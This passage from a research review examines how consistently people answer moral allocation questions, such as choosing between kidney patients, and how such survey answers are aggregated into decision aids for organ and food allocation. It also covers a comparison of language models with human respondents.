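Participants differed widely around these averages. On the contested pairs, individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

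Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for the second contested pair. Having too much to compare does not explain the changes alone either, because the easy pair described above differed in all five features, just like the contested pairs.

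How close the two patients were in a person's own judgment mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and found that people were more stable on contested pairs where those weights put the two patients further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. They had scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, so this is not just a result of consistent people getting larger weights.

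*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with eight patient features and up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, and this group may be more patient and careful than most. They departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

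These figures probably understate the problem slightly, because people look steadier when researchers ask them only a few times. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would average about 66% after six answers and 59% after twenty, since one patient usually gets chosen more often by chance.

### A week between dilemmas

Respondents change their minds about sacrificial dilemmas as well as about kidney patients. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed.

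About half of the ratings changed, but many of the changes were small. In 14% of cases, the participant crossed the midpoint, switching between thinking the person in the dilemma should do the act and thinking he should not. This happened in 8% of cases for the most stable dilemma and 20% for the least stable. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.6 points on average, so these participants were not hovering around neutral.

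Ratings of sacrificial dilemmas appear about as stable as answers to other moral questions, even though the dilemmas are hard by design. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between the two sets of ratings, and compared it with retests of other moral questionnaires, where correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. Rehren (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, which compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral statements.

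### Repeated questions about money and health

Neither kidney study included a non-moral question for comparison, so we can't conclude from them that moral preferences are unusually unstable. The same people might have been just as inconsistent about their own affairs. For a comparison, we have to look at studies in other fields that asked the same questions more than once.

Most of those studies asked only twice, so the kidney figures need converting to the rate at which two answers match. Two answers from a person who is 86% stable would match 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%, of the time. The group's average is higher because some people never change their answers. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report suggests that, on a contested pair, two answers from the same participant would match about 80% of the time.

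In *Experience and rationality under risk*, participants chose between gambles until they were nearly indifferent, then faced one of the last choices again. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions* describes a health survey that asked people twice to choose between being dead and living in the worst state of health it described. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents chose one of two packages of care or neither. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* reports a survey in which 48 people said twice whether they would want a test.

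| Question | Same answer when repeated |
|---|---|
| Kidney, easy pairs (estimated) | 98–99% |
| Kidney, contested pairs (estimated) | About 80% |
| Two gambles, nearly indifferent | 71% |
| Death or the worst state of health | 83% |
| Two packages of care, or neither | 58% |
| Whether to have a cancer test | 98% |

On these figures, moral answers are no less stable than self-interested ones. But the rows differ too much to rank. The gambles offered almost equally attractive options, the Kenyan respondents had three options instead of two, and the time between questions varied. The safest reading is that people repeat their answers when a choice is easy and often change them when it is close, whether the outcome affects themselves or others.

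Results are similar for questions that require a number. In the cancer survey, only 14 of 42 people gave exactly the same sum both times for what they would pay, although nearly everyone repeated their yes-or-no answer. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* reports that six of 21 people in Lebanon who were interviewed again after three to four weeks reversed the order of the two worst health states. Some measures of self-regarding preferences are more stable. *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* found that people's scores for patience about money changed little over a month.

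People do not always answer sensibly, even when their own interests are at stake. In *Guidance or Misdirection?*, Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026) offered 626 heart-failure patients a hypothetical choice between two medical devices and no device. Both devices carried risks and had no benefits, yet 340 patients chose one of them.

Moral and economic answers are even inconsistent in similar ways. Shoppers may prefer one of two products when they see them side by side, but the other when they judge each on its own. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in six studies that people's ranking of two actions in sacrificial dilemmas can also reverse when researchers ask differently.

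In a proper test, researchers would ask the same people both kinds of question. Respondents could choose between two kidney patients, and also between two treatments for themselves that differ in years of life gained, waiting time and ability to work. Researchers would repeat both questions after the same interval, then compare moral and self-interested choices whose options were equally far apart in value, judged by the respondent's own weights. If the moral answers still changed more often, the difference would have to come from something about moral questions.

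Inexperience with a choice may affect the stability of people's answers more than whether the choice is a moral one. In their 2024 paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues cite research showing that people form preferences about unfamiliar choices while making them, so their first few answers may not match their later ones. That would apply to a patient choosing between heart devices for the first time as much as to someone first deciding which patient should get a kidney. A transplant doctor might give more stable answers about kidney patients than about her own pension.

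Even if moral answers are no less stable than self-interested ones, their instability may matter more. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. But if someone says on Monday that capital punishment is wrong and on Tuesday that it is not, we expect her to have a reason. The diner's choice also affects only her own meal, whereas a change in a respondent's mood may leave a patient without a kidney.

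### Nora slips, Felix changes his mind

An average stability of 86% is not in itself a problem for the standard model. The logit model already allows for slips, and how many it predicts depends on the gap between the two patients' scores:

| Gap between scores | Stability | Two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 1.8 | 86% | 24% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2% |

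A person with a gap of about 1.8 on a contested pair and 4.6 on an easy one would therefore produce roughly the averages Boerstler and colleagues found, even if her weights never changed. Under the model, people should also be steadier when the gap is wider, and they were.

The harder problem is that the weights may change. Suppose Nora and Felix each judge the same pair twice a day for ten days, and each picks A in 16 of the 20 judgments. Nora's four choices of B are scattered at random. Felix picks A without hesitation for eight days, then stops caring about dependents and picks B without hesitation for the last two. Both are 80% stable, and a logit model would give both a gap of about 1.4. That describes Nora fairly well, and asking her more questions would make the estimate more precise. But averaging Felix's answers would produce weights that imply a mild preference for A, which he didn't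 have on any of the ten days.

Repeating a pair within a session helps to tell Nora and Felix apart, because Nora contradicts herself on the same day about a third of the time and Felix never does. Real people presumably behave partly like each of them.

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's weights shifted between sessions by fitting a separate model to each session and checking how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice. On average, the models' predictions matched on 79.6% of all possible pairs. The researchers also simulated respondents who always applied a fixed rule (the longest wait first, then the most dependents, and so on). Models fitted to these respondents' sessions matched on 88.6%, so imperfect fitting explains only part of the disagreement.

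The researchers take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the simulated respondents never made mistakes. If they had made mistakes as often as Nora, the models fitted to their sessions would also have agreed less, even though their rule stayed the same. Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, which suggests that participants resembled their earlier selves only a little more than they resembled other participants. But each of those models used all of a person's sessions, which made the models more precise and may have raised their agreement.

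The 2025 study provides better evidence. Keswani and colleagues found that two models of the same person agreed less the more time had passed between the sessions. Slips alone would not cause this, because they would make Nora's answers today differ from yesterday's as much as from last week's. But the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.12, so most people cannot have changed steadily or by much.

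They also sorted participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median:

- 147 people were stable in both respects, and over the sessions they relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them.
- 49 gave stable answers to the repeated pairs although their models changed. They too came to use fewer features.
- 55 changed their answers often while their models stayed much the same, as Nora's would. They tended to take many features into account.
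- 153 were unstable in both respects. The weights fitted to their answers moved a good deal from session to session, and they spent less time on each pair than the previous group did.

The last group was also the hardest to predict. When the researchers trained a model on most of a person's answers and tested it on the rest, it made 16 more wrong predictions per hundred for this group than for the 147 stable people. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can be right both times about a person who answers the same question in two ways. But in three of the four sessions tested, models trained on a single session also got worse as the unstable group answered more questions, as one would expect if changes like Felix's were common in that group.

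Weights can shift like this even in health surveys about the respondent's own life. In the survey that asked about death and the worst state of health, the researchers also used each person's answers to calculate a number that tied her health scores to death. The two versions of that number barely agreed, with a coefficient of 0.12 where 1 means perfect agreement, and agreement was no better among people who had made the same choice both times.

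### When each question depends on the last answer

Random errors can average out over a long survey, but long surveys also tire people. Active learning could shorten the survey by using a respondent's earlier answers to choose later questions. This is efficient when the earlier answers are dependable, but mistakes in them can make the results less accurate.

One simple approach is to ask about patients whose scores seem nearly equal. If a researcher already knows that Nora would choose a patient with three dependents over an otherwise identical patient with none, asking Nora again adds little. The researcher learns more by finding out how many extra years of waiting would offset the dependents. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the questions that best show where a person's choice would change are also the ones that person answers least consistently.

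A Bayesian approach handles this better. It keeps track of many sets of weights that fit the answers so far, and picks the question with the highest value of:

information = uncertainty about her answer − uncertainty that would remain if we knew her weights

Suppose every plausible set of weights gives a respondent a 50% chance of choosing patient A. Her answer then has 1 bit of uncertainty, the maximum, but it would be just as uncertain if we knew her weights, so we learn nothing about them by asking. Now suppose half of the plausible sets give A a 90% chance and the other half 10%. Her answer again has 1 bit of uncertainty, but only about 0.47 bits would remain if we knew her weights. Asking therefore gives us, on average, about 0.53 bits of information about her weights, because her answer helps to show which half is right.

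Keswani and colleagues (2024) used simulated respondents to compare both approaches with the simplest alternative, picking pairs at random. Most respondents used a weighted sum with randomly drawn weights. After up to 50 questions, the researchers checked how many of 1,000 new choices the fitted weights predicted correctly.

The researchers then made the respondents harder to model. Some changed their preferences after 10, 20 or 30 questions, for example by dropping every feature except the most important one or by switching to entirely new weights. Others decided in ways that a weighted sum cannot represent, such as by using cut-offs, though the researchers still fitted one. A third group gave noisy answers. Some of these respondents had response noise, meaning that their weights stayed constant but chance affected their final choices, as it does for Nora. Others had preference noise, meaning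 that they drew slightly different weights for every question.

| Simulated respondent | Adaptive questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| New preferences after 10 questions, 5 features | Bayesian method recovers and does better within about 10 to 20 questions |
| New preferences after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| Cut-offs, few features | No better, sometimes worse |
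| A few features that affect each other's weight | Better after 30 questions |
| Response noise | Bayesian method better, even with a lot of noise |
| Preference noise | About the same, unless the noise is small |

A late change in preferences does the most harm because the method has used its early questions to estimate preferences the respondent no longer has. Those answers stay in the data and influence the choice of new questions. Random questions are less efficient at the start, but they do not depend on her earlier answers. Ten features also mean twice as many weights to relearn as five, and a survey of 50 questions may end before the method has relearned them.

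Preference noise is damaging for a different reason. If the respondent's weights vary from question to question, no exact line separates the patients she would choose from those she would reject. The researcher may then learn no more from a question carefully chosen to locate that line than from a random one.

These results come from simulations, and some of the simulated changes were drastic. Few people probably switch to entirely new weights halfway through a survey. The simulations cannot show how often active learning would fail with real respondents, and Keswani and colleagues concede that the same problems can arise when preferences are not moral. The results are more useful for showing what a researcher needs to know before relying on active learning. She can expect a Bayesian method to save questions if people mostly just make occasional mistakes, but it may offer no advantage if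 their weights keep changing or they use cut-offs that her model leaves out.

Researchers can reduce the error caused by changing answers by giving recent answers more weight than old ones. This would suit Felix, whose early answers no longer describe him. It would give too little weight to Nora's early answers, which are as informative as her later ones. Whether to use this weighting therefore depends on why the answers changed.

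### Reflection or fatigue?

Suppose Ines considers all eight features of each patient in her first session, but by her fifth she considers little besides years of life gained. The 147 steadiest participants in the 2025 study moved in this direction, though usually less far.

She may be tired. Sessions in that study took 22 minutes on average, and a person who has compared hundreds of fictional patients might well start to skip most of the list. In that case the hospital should use her early answers, which she gave while she was still reading everything. But she may instead have started by giving some weight to everything on the screen because it was there, and gradually decided that most of it should not affect who gets a kidney. Then the hospital should use her later answers.

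A respondent who keeps choosing the patient with more years to gain may be convinced that this is right, or she may just be tired. More sessions would not show which, because she could go on making the same choices either way. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of learning from choices, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. The same problem arises when people keep changing their answers. They may not have settled views yet, or they may be treating each case as a new problem because a life depends on it.

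A researcher can test for fatigue by changing the conditions. If Ines considers all eight features again after a week's rest, or when the survey contains ten pairs instead of sixty, fatigue is the likelier explanation. If she still looks only at years of life, she may have reached a conclusion or got into a habit. The researcher could also show her two contradictory answers and ask which one she stands by. This lets Ines decide which should count, but she may pick one merely to appear consistent.

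Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back a third time to find out whether those who had changed their judgements had done so for a reason, such as having thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone. Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) says in a summary of the work, *How stable are moral judgments*, that they found no evidence for this or for the other explanations they examined. This is evidence against the view that most changes come from reflection, at least over a week in which nobody gave the participants new arguments. The changes may not all have been noise, though, because people can change their minds without remembering what persuaded them.

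People may also misdescribe how they decide. At the end of the 2025 study, participants who had completed every session rated how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most stable answers gave the ratings furthest from their fitted weights, probably because they named more features than they used. So if Ines says in her last session that she considered everything, the hospital should not assume that she did. If she says that she stopped counting past crimes because the courts had already punished them, she has given a reason that another person could assess. If she says that she stopped reading the line about past crimes, her later answers don't show what she thinks about crime.

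## Building decision aids from stakeholders' moral answers

A hospital that wants to turn thousands of survey answers into a rule for patients who were not in the survey has to decide which patient features the rule may use, how to combine the answers of people who disagree, and how much power to give the rule. Freedman and colleagues made all of these decisions for a simulated kidney exchange.

### From a survey to a kidney exchange

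Many people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade donors. Suppose Lena has blood type A and her brother, who is willing to donate, has type B. Paul and Rosa both have type B, and each has a willing donor with type A. Lena's brother can give a kidney to either Paul or Rosa, and that patient's donor can give one to Lena. Her brother can donate only one kidney, so either Paul or Rosa goes without.

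Nobody can find the best set of trades by hand when there are many pairs and three or four of them can trade in a circle, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use computer programs. Most exchanges also give each possible transplant a weight, which a committee often sets ad hoc. Freedman and colleagues wanted to base the weights on the public's moral judgements instead.

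The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four characteristics of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and other aspects of health had 44 and 9. Dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5. The researchers kept the top three. Age had an advantage because the instructions gave it as an example. The researchers also note that people who did not think of a feature, such as a criminal record, might have approved of it if asked directly.

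Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients who differed in age, drinking before diagnosis and general health. Two versions of each feature make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with one score for each kind of patient. Here the score p equals e^u, where u is the utility in the logit formula, so the probability of choosing A is:

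P(A) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

| Age | Drinks | Other health problems | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
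| 70 | 5 a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, so the model predicts that people would choose the first over the second about 81% of the time. It does not mean that saving the first is four times as important, because people could agree almost unanimously even if the difference were small. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) says the kidney study's main limitation is that it uses such scores as measures of social benefit. The seven lower scores add up to only 0.483, so a program that maximised the total score would save one patient of the top kind rather than seven patients, one of each other kind.

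Freedman and colleagues prevented this by using the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks the set of trades with the highest total score among those that reach this number. The researchers thought any other use of the scores would be inappropriate, since no survey question had compared different numbers of patients. In our example, two people get a kidney whether Lena trades with Paul or with Rosa. If Paul is 30, Rosa is 70 and they are otherwise alike, the program picks Paul.

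The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the scores. Both versions matched about 62% of all pairs. Each kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them the program matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of the difference occurred among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, who can receive a kidney only from a type O donor. The public's views about age and drinking therefore mainly affected patients who already had the worst prospects. Freedman and colleagues don't say whether this counts for or against using the scores.

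They also tried nearly equal scores, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. This can change a decision. Suppose the program has to choose between saving the first and last patients in the table and saving the second and third. The first and last have the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.339), but the second and third do under the nearly equal scores (1.997 to 1.993). In the simulations, however, the change made very little difference to any group's chances. This is reassuring, because the size of a score partly reflects how consistently people answer. But the survey could measure the order directly because there were only eight kinds of patient. With exact ages and a dozen other features, there would be far too many kinds to compare, and the order itself would depend on the weights.

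The question participants answered also differs from the decision their answers were used to make. Participants read about kidney waiting lists and imagined giving a single kidney to one of two patients. In the simulated exchange, a patient who is not matched stays in the pool and may be matched later. A respondent might accept drinking as a reason to make a patient wait longer, but not as a reason to let him die. Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights on real patients. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, though they note that medical training does not seem especially useful for judging how much a patient's children should matter.

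### Interests, judgements and double counting

Freedman and colleagues got one score for each kind of patient by pooling 8,092 choices as if one rather inconsistent person had made them all. Whether this is a good way to combine answers depends on what the answers express.

If people are reporting their interests, the size of each interest should count. Suppose moving a hospital's dialysis clinic would save ten patients ten minutes each but put the clinic out of reach of an eleventh. The move would win a vote by ten to one, but the eleventh patient has far more at stake, and most people would think that a good reason to leave the clinic where it is.

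If people are reporting judgements about what is right, a large stake gives nobody extra authority, and the reason to combine answers is that the group may be more accurate than its members. Suppose three judges each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

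The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument in 1785. The figure approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a similar hope from Conitzer and colleagues, that combining people's moral views will cancel out the mistakes peculiar to each person. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) also looks for voting rules whose results come close to an approximate "ground-truth ethical principle".

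By the same calculation, if each of the three judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than one of them. Pooling reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that most respondents share. It also assumes there is a correct answer. If two people can disagree about whose life is better without either being mistaken, as Mongin argued, a majority shows only what most people think. Following the majority may still be a fair way to settle the matter.

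Mixing the two kinds of answer causes a further problem. Suppose a hospital can either open its clinic on Saturdays, worth 10 to Ana, or install a lift, worth 4 each to Ben and Carl. It asks all three what each option is worth and adds up the answers. Someone who answers impartially reports the total benefit to everyone, which is 10 for the clinic and 8 for the lift.

| How they answer | Clinic | Lift |
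|---|---|---|
| All three for themselves | 10 | 8 |
| All three impartially | 30 | 24 |
| Ana impartially, Ben and Carl for themselves | 10 | 16 |

In the last row, the lift gets 8 from Ana and 4 each from Ben and Carl. Ana loses because she answered impartially while the other two considered only themselves. Ben's and Carl's interests each count twice, once in their own answers and once in hers, but Ana's interest counts only in her own answer. If everyone answers impartially, no one is put at a disadvantage, because everyone's interests count three times.

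In the 1970s, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what we get ourselves, from external preferences, about what other people get. He argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, and he was especially worried about prejudice. If many people want former prisoners to get fewer kidneys, adding up everyone's preferences makes former prisoners worse off simply because others dislike them.

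Dworkin proposed excluding external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get. That would exclude every answer in the kidney survey, because no respondent stands to get a kidney. A hospital therefore needs another justification for using the answers, and the most plausible one is that they are moral judgements. In that case, respondents' reasons matter, and the hospital has grounds to reject an answer that rests on prejudice.

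Patients, donors and staff have their own interests, so a survey of stakeholders should ask about interests and judgements separately. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a related method for public budgets, which treats citizens both as voters with individual wishes and as evaluators of the proposed projects. The participants decide together how to balance the two roles before the program runs.

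### Letting models vote

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices before combining the models. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They used about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people. That is an average of 14 each, which is few for estimating how much a person cares about the number of victims and their age, gender, health and species.

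Each person's model is a weighted sum with normally distributed noise. Noothigattu and colleagues then average everyone's weights, so that a car can decide in a split second without running a million models. When a dilemma arises, the car picks the option that scores highest under the average weights. They prove that, under their model, many common voting rules would accept this option, so designers need not argue over which rule to use.

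But averaging people's scores determines much of the outcome before any vote. Suppose three people judge whether a car should spare a pedestrian or its passenger, and their scores for sparing the pedestrian are 1, 1 and −3. Under the model, the first two would spare the pedestrian 84% of the time and the third almost never. If each person's choices counted equally, the pedestrian would get about 56% of the votes. The average score is −0.33, however, so the car spares the passenger. The third person prevails because she answers more consistently. Noothigattu and colleagues say that they would ideally match the average of people's votes, but they found no straightforward way to calculate it, so they averaged utilities instead.

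Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, avoided this by using the models' outputs as votes. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that distribute it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built models of how they thought the service should allocate donations. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which reuses the results, lists 18 such models with eight features, including travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since an organisation last received food.

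When a donation arrives, each model ranks the organisations and the program combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With five organisations, a model gives 4 points to its first choice, 3 to its second and so on down to 0. A person who answers very consistently has no more influence than anyone else. But the rule ignores how strongly she feels, since the gap between first and second place is always one point.

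The Borda rule can also make a choice between two organisations depend on which others are available. In an example adapted from Noothigattu and colleagues, one model ranks five organisations X, U, V, Y, W, and another ranks them Y, W, X, U, V. X wins by 6 points to Y's 5. If U and V are closed, Y wins by 3 points to 2, although neither model has changed its ranking of X and Y. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the Borda rule is applied to their averaged model, but the proof does not cover a vote among separate models.

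Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs and considered the combined program fair. When the researchers tested the program on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers without reducing efficiency. This test is better evidence than a simulation with invented recipients, but it doesn't show how the program would have performed in daily use.

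Unlike respondents to the kidney survey, these participants had something at stake. A volunteer who gives travel time a large weight may want to save on petrol, or may think that shorter trips let the service feed more people. An organisation in a poor neighbourhood may favour poor neighbourhoods because it thinks this is just, or because it wants the food. The vote treats these reasons alike, so it could count some interests twice. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for AI systems built from many people's contributions, and says designers could give more weight to those who contributed more. That would be hard to justify in a hospital, because a large contribution does not make a person more affected by a decision or a better judge of it.

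### Asking about attributes or about results

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which oversees organ allocation in the United States, ranks lung patients by a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency, expected benefit and distance from the donor, and is considering doing the same for heart patients. To help set the weights, it invites anyone to compare two attributes in the abstract, such as blood type and distance, and say which should matter more if all else is equal (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*).

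The network uses the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty published in 1977. In its standard form, respondents also say how many times more important one attribute is than the other. If a respondent considers urgency twice as important as benefit, and benefit three times as important as distance, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. To be consistent, she should consider urgency six times as important as distance. If she doesn't, the researcher can measure the inconsistency.

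These questions are quick to answer and don't require anyone to choose between two patients. But it is hard to say whether urgency matters more than distance without knowing how much more urgent one case is and how far the organ has to travel. A respondent may be thinking of 20 miles or 2,000. Baron found that people often judge the importance of a good without considering its amount, and these questions don't state any amounts.

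Zilberstein and colleagues make a different objection, which also applies to choices between patients. They think such questions confuse means with ends. Suppose a respondent favours the patient who lives closer to the donor because she thinks a short journey improves his chance of survival. That is a factual belief, and she may misjudge the size of the effect. If the researcher instead asks how much she cares about survival, a computer can work out how much distance should count.

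They therefore asked people to compare the results of whole allocation policies. The table shows one comparison, with the average weights they later estimated.

| Yearly result | Policy A | Policy B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
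| Transplant rate for biologically hard-to-match patients | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

The screen also showed the percentages as numbers of people. Policy B would mean 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could choose either policy or say it was too close to call.

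The 26 people who finished came from academic communities and answered about 40 questions each, with each question depending on their earlier answers. In a test on ten random questions per person, the fitted weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding those that were too close to call. The weights varied a good deal from person to person, especially for hard-to-match patients, where the standard deviation of 0.16 exceeded the average weight.

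Using the average weights, the researchers trained a program to allocate hearts and tested it on US records from April to December 2019. They compared it with the best allocation possible with perfect knowledge of the future. The existing policy achieved 66% of that ideal score, and the program achieved 95%. The program did better than the existing policy on every result except distance.

Most of the improvement did not require asking people about their values, because a simpler program, which gave each heart to the patient with the most years to gain, scored 92%. The survey-based program raised the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities to 66.2%, compared with 60.8% under the simpler program, while gaining almost as many years of life. All of the scores depend on weights from 26 people, whom the researchers did not select to represent patients or the public.

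Asking about results also has the advantage of making respondents think about a policy for everyone instead of sympathising with one patient. But it cannot reveal objections to how a policy achieves its results. Two policies might have the same six totals even though one passes over patients with criminal records. A respondent who thinks this is wrong has no way to say so, and the program won't count it against the policy. If moral preferences are partly about acts, a hospital needs to ask about means as well as results.

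### Could a language model answer instead?

Surveys are slow, so a hospital might want to ask a language model which patient people would choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with human respondents from three earlier kidney studies. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the detailed findings may not hold for newer ones.

The models usually agreed with people when one patient had a clear advantage. Of the eight kinds of patient in the kidney exchange study, every model ranked the same two highest and the same two lowest as people did. The models differed from people in how they weighed the features against each other. People usually put age before drinking, but would still choose a 70-year-old in good health who rarely drank over a 30-year-old with a history of cancer who drank heavily. Both DeepSeek models always chose the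 younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

The models and people differed most on Boerstler and colleagues' contested pairs. In several of these, most models favoured the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and work hours, and less to waiting time. Most participants in the kidney interviews refused to consider work hours.

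The models also showed far less disagreement than people. In one set of 14 choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. When the researchers put the same choices to each model 60 times, between 0.2% and 6.2% of its answers differed from its usual choice. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model's repeated answers with answers from many people, which could be expected to vary more. They argue that a hospital would in practice consult a single model again and again, so its patients would get one view presented as if nobody disputed it. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when they could, even when the researchers reworded the option as a request for more information.

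The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten further choices per person. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%, but a decision tree, a much simpler method that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, reached 78% with the same data. When coin flips were allowed, the trained models flipped coins more often but usually in the wrong cases, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people had flipped one. A hospital would therefore still have to survey people to train such a model, and would gain little over a simpler model that it could inspect.

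### Design choices and how well researchers have tested them

Some of these problems have practical remedies, though researchers have tested most of them in surveys rather than in working decision aids.

The survey should tell respondents which standpoint to take, because people with something at stake may otherwise answer from self-interest while others answer impartially. Huang and colleagues' ventilator experiments show that such an instruction can change answers a great deal, but also that many people don't follow it. A hospital should therefore check that respondents understood the instruction, and ask patients and staff about their own interests in separate questions.

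Respondents should also be able to choose neither patient. In Freedman and colleagues' survey, someone who thought drinking should never count still had to choose between two patients who differed only in their drinking. People use such an option when they have it, as they did with McElfresh's coin flip and Zilberstein and colleagues' "too close to call", but neither option records why. The hospital would learn more from separate buttons for equal claims, missing information and a difference that should not matter, but Dickerson and colleagues tested different wordings like these only on language models.

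Repeating some questions shows whether a person's answers are slips, changes of mind or settled views. Boerstler and colleagues tested this thoroughly, but to study stability rather than to build an aid. If respondents often reverse their choice between two patients, the aid could treat the two as tied and leave the decision to a doctor or a lottery. Another study would need to test whether patients would accept this.

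Recording reasons can help when the same answer could come from conviction, fatigue or a false belief. Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether reasons improve predictions, using 13 respondents who had explained some of their choices. They gave three language models the explanations and the earlier answers, and the best model predicted 79.2% of the test answers. The weighted sum, which ignored the explanations, predicted 82.3%. The difference is only four of 130 test answers, which is too small to conclude that reasons make predictions worse. A hospital may still need reasons to find answers that rest on a factual mistake and ask those questions again.

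A hospital can guard against badly fitting models by showing people the models built from their answers. Lee and colleagues' participants said that their models represented them well, and the process also exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's managers made decisions. But the researchers warn that the way people build a model may influence the beliefs it records. People can also be confident in a wrong description of themselves. The most consistent respondents to the kidney questions made this mistake when they rated which features had influenced them. A stricter test would show each person a few new cases on which two plausible models disagree, and ask which choice they endorse.

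Finally, somebody has to limit which features may count, because a model that predicts people's choices well will also reproduce their prejudices. Freedman and colleagues asked the public first, and left race out of the patient descriptions so that the program could not learn to use it directly. They admit that subtler bias may remain, since other features can be related to race. A public vote is also an unreliable safeguard. In their first survey, more people wanted to consider criminal records than to exclude them, by 9 to 4, so this feature would have met the researchers' test of acceptability if they had kept more than three features. Noothigattu and colleagues would let their model decide only among options that the law allows. A hospital could similarly have its lawyers and ethics committee rule out features before the survey begins, and publish their reasons so that patients can challenge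 them.
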